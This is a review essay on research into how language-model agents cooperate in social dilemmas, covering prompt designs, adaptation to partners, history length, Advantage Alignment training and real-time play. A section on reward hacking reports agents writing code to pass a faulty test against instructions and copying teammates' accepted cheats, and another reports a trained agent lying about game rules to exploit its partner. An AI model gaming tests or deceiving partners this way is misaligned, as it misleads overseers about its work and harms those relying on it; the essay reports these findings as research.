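A language model can read a description of a dilemma and reason about the other players from the start, whereas agents trained from scratch in a grid world have to learn that a partner's early actions are informative. Each round, researchers usually send the model a prompt with the rules, the state of play and some record of past moves, and ask for an action. A program carries out the actions and writes the results into the next prompt.

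The prompts differ in ways that limit what a model can respond to. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tell each model to maximise its own points and show it the last three rounds. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) show every player's moves since the first round, but their basic prompt gives the player no goal. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) use each model only before play begins, to describe a strategy and turn it into computer code. During play, the code receives the number of players who cooperated in earlier rounds but not their identities. In most of these games the players cannot exchange messages.

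Most of the tests study responses to past moves because each choice is a single word or number. The program collects every answer before revealing any, so players learn nothing about a choice while a model is still reasoning, and answering quickly brings no advantage. Other players can see a choice in progress only if it takes several actions to carry out, or if the game continues while the models think. Both designs are expensive because they require many model calls. A round of the Prisoner's Dilemma takes two calls, whereas five agents choosing an action at every step of five 400-step trials need up to 10,000.

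### Watching others clean

*OpenSocialJax* does use choices that take many steps. Its two games are versions of Cleanup (the river game) and Harvest (the orchard game) with hidden rules. In the first, an agent must discover which pairs of tools remove which kinds of waste. In the second, it must discover how much reward each kind of apple gives and how fast it grows back. The hidden rules stay the same for five trials. Each agent receives a written log of what it has seen others do, but it can't see their scores or the tools they hold.

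The researchers tested eight models, first in teams of five copies of the same model. For nearly every model, fewer agents shared the cleaning as the trials went on, and the agents' notes suggest that watching others clean was part of the reason. One GPT-6-Sol agent cleared no waste in the first two trials but ate 10 apples in the first and 15 in the second. In the second trial, it saw one teammate clear 12 squares of waste and another partly clean 11. It concluded that it should let them clean while it harvested.

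Claude Opus 5.5 earned the most in both games. In the river game, its agents could not see which tools their teammates were using, but they inferred them from what happened to the waste and chose tools to complement them. The teammates were still cleaning at the time, so this comes close to inferring a choice while it is being carried out.

The researchers then put five different models in one team. In the river game, where one agent could keep the river clean alone, Claude noticed that some of the others had almost stopped cleaning and did a growing share of the work itself. The team collected more apples than any single-model team except the all-Claude one, but Claude earned far less than it had among copies of itself. In the orchard game, where no single agent could protect the trees, Claude saw the others strip them and stopped leaving apples to regrow because, according to its notes,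 the apples it held back mostly went to others.

Each model played only three sets of hidden rules per game, and the size of the view never changed. The notes are evidence that agents used what they saw, but the study did not compare them with agents who could not see each other.

### Responding to partners but not to risk

Huynh and colleagues tested more directly whether models adapt. In their game, six players start with 40 units each and contribute 0, 2 or 4 to a shared pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool reaches 120, everyone keeps what they have left. Otherwise, with probability p, they all lose everything. An equal split would be 20 each, or 2 per round. The players choose privately, then see what everyone contributed.

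When p is 0.9, the choice between contributing 20 and contributing nothing is a kind of Stag Hunt. Each player keeps 20 if all contribute and an average of 4 if nobody does. A player who contributes alone averages 2, and the only player to hold back averages 4, because the pool misses its target. So a player should contribute if the others will. When p is 0.1, there is no dilemma, because the players average 36 by contributing nothing and keep only 20 by reaching the target.

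The researchers ran 3,950 games with five models. When copies of one model played together, four of the five models contributed about 20 units each at every level of risk above zero. Four also contributed at zero risk, when contributing could only lower their own payoff. Two of these four almost entirely stopped contributing at zero risk when told that only their own final payoff mattered.

In another 1,000 of the games, one model played with five scripted partners. If the partners never contributed, the target was out of reach after six or seven rounds. If they always contributed 4, the pool was full after five or six. In both cases the model would have earned most by contributing nothing. The table shows the average number of units each model contributed before and after the outcome was settled.

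| | GPT-5.6 Luna | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Qwen3-235B | Grok 4.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partners give 0: before | 8.5 | 13.6 | 7.7 | 17.8 | 19.6 |
| Partners give 0: after | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 12.1 | 11.1 |
| Partners give 4: before | 4.5 | 10.9 | 14.2 | 12.3 | 16.7 |
| Partners give 4: after | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.1 | 8.1 | 16.2 |

The first three models used the record at least well enough to stop contributing once it was pointless. Qwen contributed most to partners who contributed nothing. The prompt did not show the running total, so some of the late contributions may be arithmetic errors.

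For every model except Grok, the type of partner explained between 69% and 92% of the variation in contributions, and risk explained at most 5%. For a player who always chose the best response, risk would have explained half of the variation. So these models responded to their partners, but rarely in the most profitable way.

Simultaneous choice can make a group miss its target when one player stops contributing in the last round. Qwen usually contributed 2 in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the last. Groups of six Gemini players never missed the target, but groups of five Gemini players and one Qwen player reached it in only 11 of 30 games. Any one of the Gemini players could have covered the gap by contributing 4 instead of 2, but they saw the shortfall only when the game was over.

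### What a record of past moves reveals

A record of past rounds can mislead a player about its partner. In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026), a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, played 250 games of the Prisoner's Dilemma against five simple strategies, seeing the ten most recent rounds. After each sentence of the model's reasoning, the researchers asked it what kind of opponent it faced and what it would do. Its answer about the opponent usually settled before its answer about what it would do.

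The model soon recognised unconditional cooperators and exploited them. Against tit for tat, it misidentified the opponent in almost half of all rounds, usually after identifying it correctly earlier in its reasoning. Not all of these mistakes were reasoning errors, because tit for tat and constant defection leave identical records after ten rounds of mutual defection. One cooperative move would have distinguished them, but the model increasingly took its opponent for a constant defector and defected, which led to more mutual defection.

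In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) found that a longer record of past play often reduced cooperation. They tested seven models in four games of up to 500 rounds and varied how many past rounds the players could see. Cooperation declined with longer histories in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, and stayed at 95% or more in the other ten. The table gives four examples. In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest and the other whether to share the returns.

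| Model | Game | 2 rounds visible | 10 rounds | 80 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Prisoner's Dilemma | 92% | 23% | 21% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Public goods | 75% | 23% | 4% |
| Gemma-3-12B | Trust game | 51% | 32% | 10% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Public goods | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Liu and colleagues' explanation is that an occasional defection provokes retaliation, and both stay in view for as long as the record lasts. To check whether prompt length was the cause instead, they kept 80 rounds in view in the trust game but replaced the oldest 78 with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models they tested. This is strong evidence that the moves in the record affect cooperation. But the invented rounds changed the model's own past moves as well as its partner's, so the model may have been continuing its own pattern rather than reciprocating.

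Written reasoning often made the decline worse. In the most extreme case, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated in every round when it gave only its decision, but in only 7% of rounds when it reasoned first. The researchers also retrained Mistral-7B on examples of reasoning about long-term benefits, after which it cooperated almost all the time in three of the four games. But 98% of those examples ended in cooperation, and the retrained model played only copies of itself, so it may simply have learned to cooperate whatever its partner does.

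Tewolde and colleagues varied whose past the players could see. They tested six models in four dilemmas, all with simultaneous choices. In one-off games, every model except the older GPT-4o nearly always defected. In the repeated versions, another round followed with probability 0.8. The scores below run from 0, if everyone defects, to 1, if everyone cooperates.

| What the player sees | Average score |
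|---|---|
| Nothing (one-off game) | 0.07 |
| Past rounds with the same partner | 0.59 |
| A new partner's past rounds with others | 0.32 |
| The same, plus the past of those others | 0.23 |

A partner's record with other players was a poor substitute for shared experience. The models even cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no record. The good record may not be the cause, because partners without a record appear only in the first round, when nobody has yet been exploited. The difference is also small compared with the variation in the results.

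Hiding information from agents can change their behavior even if that information has no bearing on payoffs. In a market game in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), the price depends only on the sum of the players' actions. Models learned to cooperate when they saw each player's action, but behaved erratically when they saw only the sum. The paper attributes this to a built-in sense of fairness. Another possible reason is that the sum doesn't show which player stopped cooperating, so the others can't direct their response at that player.

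### Training models to reciprocate

*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) found that ordinary reinforcement learning made language models greedy. Models from several families began with some tendency to cooperate in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and lost it as they were trained for their own reward.

The researchers then adapted a method called Advantage Alignment. An action's advantage is how much better it turns out than the player's average prospects at that point. Ordinary training reinforces an agent's actions in proportion to its own advantage, A₁. The new method adds a second term:

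A₁(now) + β × A₂(now) × (discounted sum of the agent's own recent advantages),

where A₂ is the partner's advantage and β sets the strength of the effect, with the discount factor absorbed into it here. If the agent has been doing well, the sum is positive and training favours actions that also benefit the partner. If it has been doing badly, the sum is negative and training favours actions that hurt the partner. The method needs the partner's advantages during training. Afterwards, the agent relies only on what it can observe.

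In the researchers' most demanding game, two players divide a set of coins. Each privately holds rock, paper or scissors, and each coin is worth 10 to the player with the winning hand and 1 to the other. The players take turns sending one message each, then simultaneously propose how to divide the coins. The players then see both hands and both proposals before the next round.

| Training | Average reward with a copy of itself | Average reward against a greedy agent |
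|---|---|---|
| For its own reward (greedy) | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| For the sum of both rewards | 49.9 | 17.5 |
| Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 26.2 |

The partner's visible behaviour makes this reciprocity possible. In one game, an agent answered a greedy proposal with a greedy proposal, then cooperated again after its partner did. The game reveals the hands, so a player can also find out afterwards whether a message was a lie. A new selfish agent learned to cooperate when trained against a fixed Advantage Alignment agent, but when trained against GPT-OSS-120B it learned to exploit its partner, sometimes by claiming that scissors beat rock.

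Two of the eight training runs ended in greedy play, so the training is not fully reliable. The researchers never withheld the revealed hands and proposals, so they did not measure how much reciprocity depends on seeing them. An agent can punish a greedy proposal only in the next round, because the proposals are simultaneous.

### Copying a teammate's cheating

Seeing what others do can change agents' behaviour even where there is no dilemma. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that no correct solution could pass. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test, but 7% of GPT-5.6 Luna agents working alone cheated in this way. In teams, agents could open their teammates' work from the previous round, which was labelled "accepted" or "rejected". Of those who saw an accepted cheat,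 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

Seventeen other experiments, with 20,111 agents in total, controlled what the record contained. Adding one example of accepted cheating to the record raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna and from 9% to 86% for GPT-4.1. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. In networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the previous work of six neighbours, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

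This is good evidence that observed conduct influences most of these models, but not that they defect in social dilemmas. Vaid's agents had no payoffs that depended on one another's choices, so copying a cheat was neither retaliation nor exploitation. The agents could also learn how to cheat from the record, because a teammate's cheat was working code that passed the test, whereas players in a Prisoner's Dilemma already know how to defect. Copying also depended on approval, falling from 96% to 68% when a note added that an audit had reversed the acceptance.

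### Moves in turn and in real time

No 2026 test found so far changes only whether a language model can see its partner's unfinished choice. Three come close in different ways.

In the repeated Stag Hunt of *Be Careful Who You Trust* (2026), agents choose in turn and see public reports, some of them false, of the choices already made in that round. Later players can therefore respond to the current round, as in a sequential game with noisy observations. The experiments vary the group size and the numbers of hunters needed, corrupted agents and rounds, but do not compare sequential with simultaneous choice.

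*Cooperation Breakdown in LLM Agents Under Communication Delays* (Nishimoto, Asatani and Sakata, 2026) varies the reaction lag between two copies of GPT-5-mini or Claude Sonnet 4 playing a Prisoner's Dilemma. The agents play for a simulated minute and may change action every second, but a change takes effect, and becomes visible to the partner, after a delay of up to 20 seconds. Mutual cooperation was highest with no delay, fell at 5 and 10 seconds, and partly recovered at 15 and 20. In Friedman and Oprea's experiments with people, by contrast, cooperation fell as the lag grew.

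Nishimoto and colleagues suggest that a moderate delay makes defection tempting and leaves time for rounds of retaliation, while a long delay leaves time for only a few. A simple program that combined tit for tat with delay-driven defection produced the same pattern. But each condition had only ten games, and the prompts gave the agents highly agreeable and anxious personalities. The agents also saw only the last 15 seconds of history. With a 20-second delay, an agent's defection had disappeared from the record by the time its partner's response arrived, so the agent may not have recognised the response as retaliation.

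The shooting game of Wang and colleagues is not a social dilemma, but it keeps running while the models compute their answers. The program stores only the latest view for each agent, so a model that takes 81 game steps to answer receives about one view in 81 and could miss the start of a partner's move.
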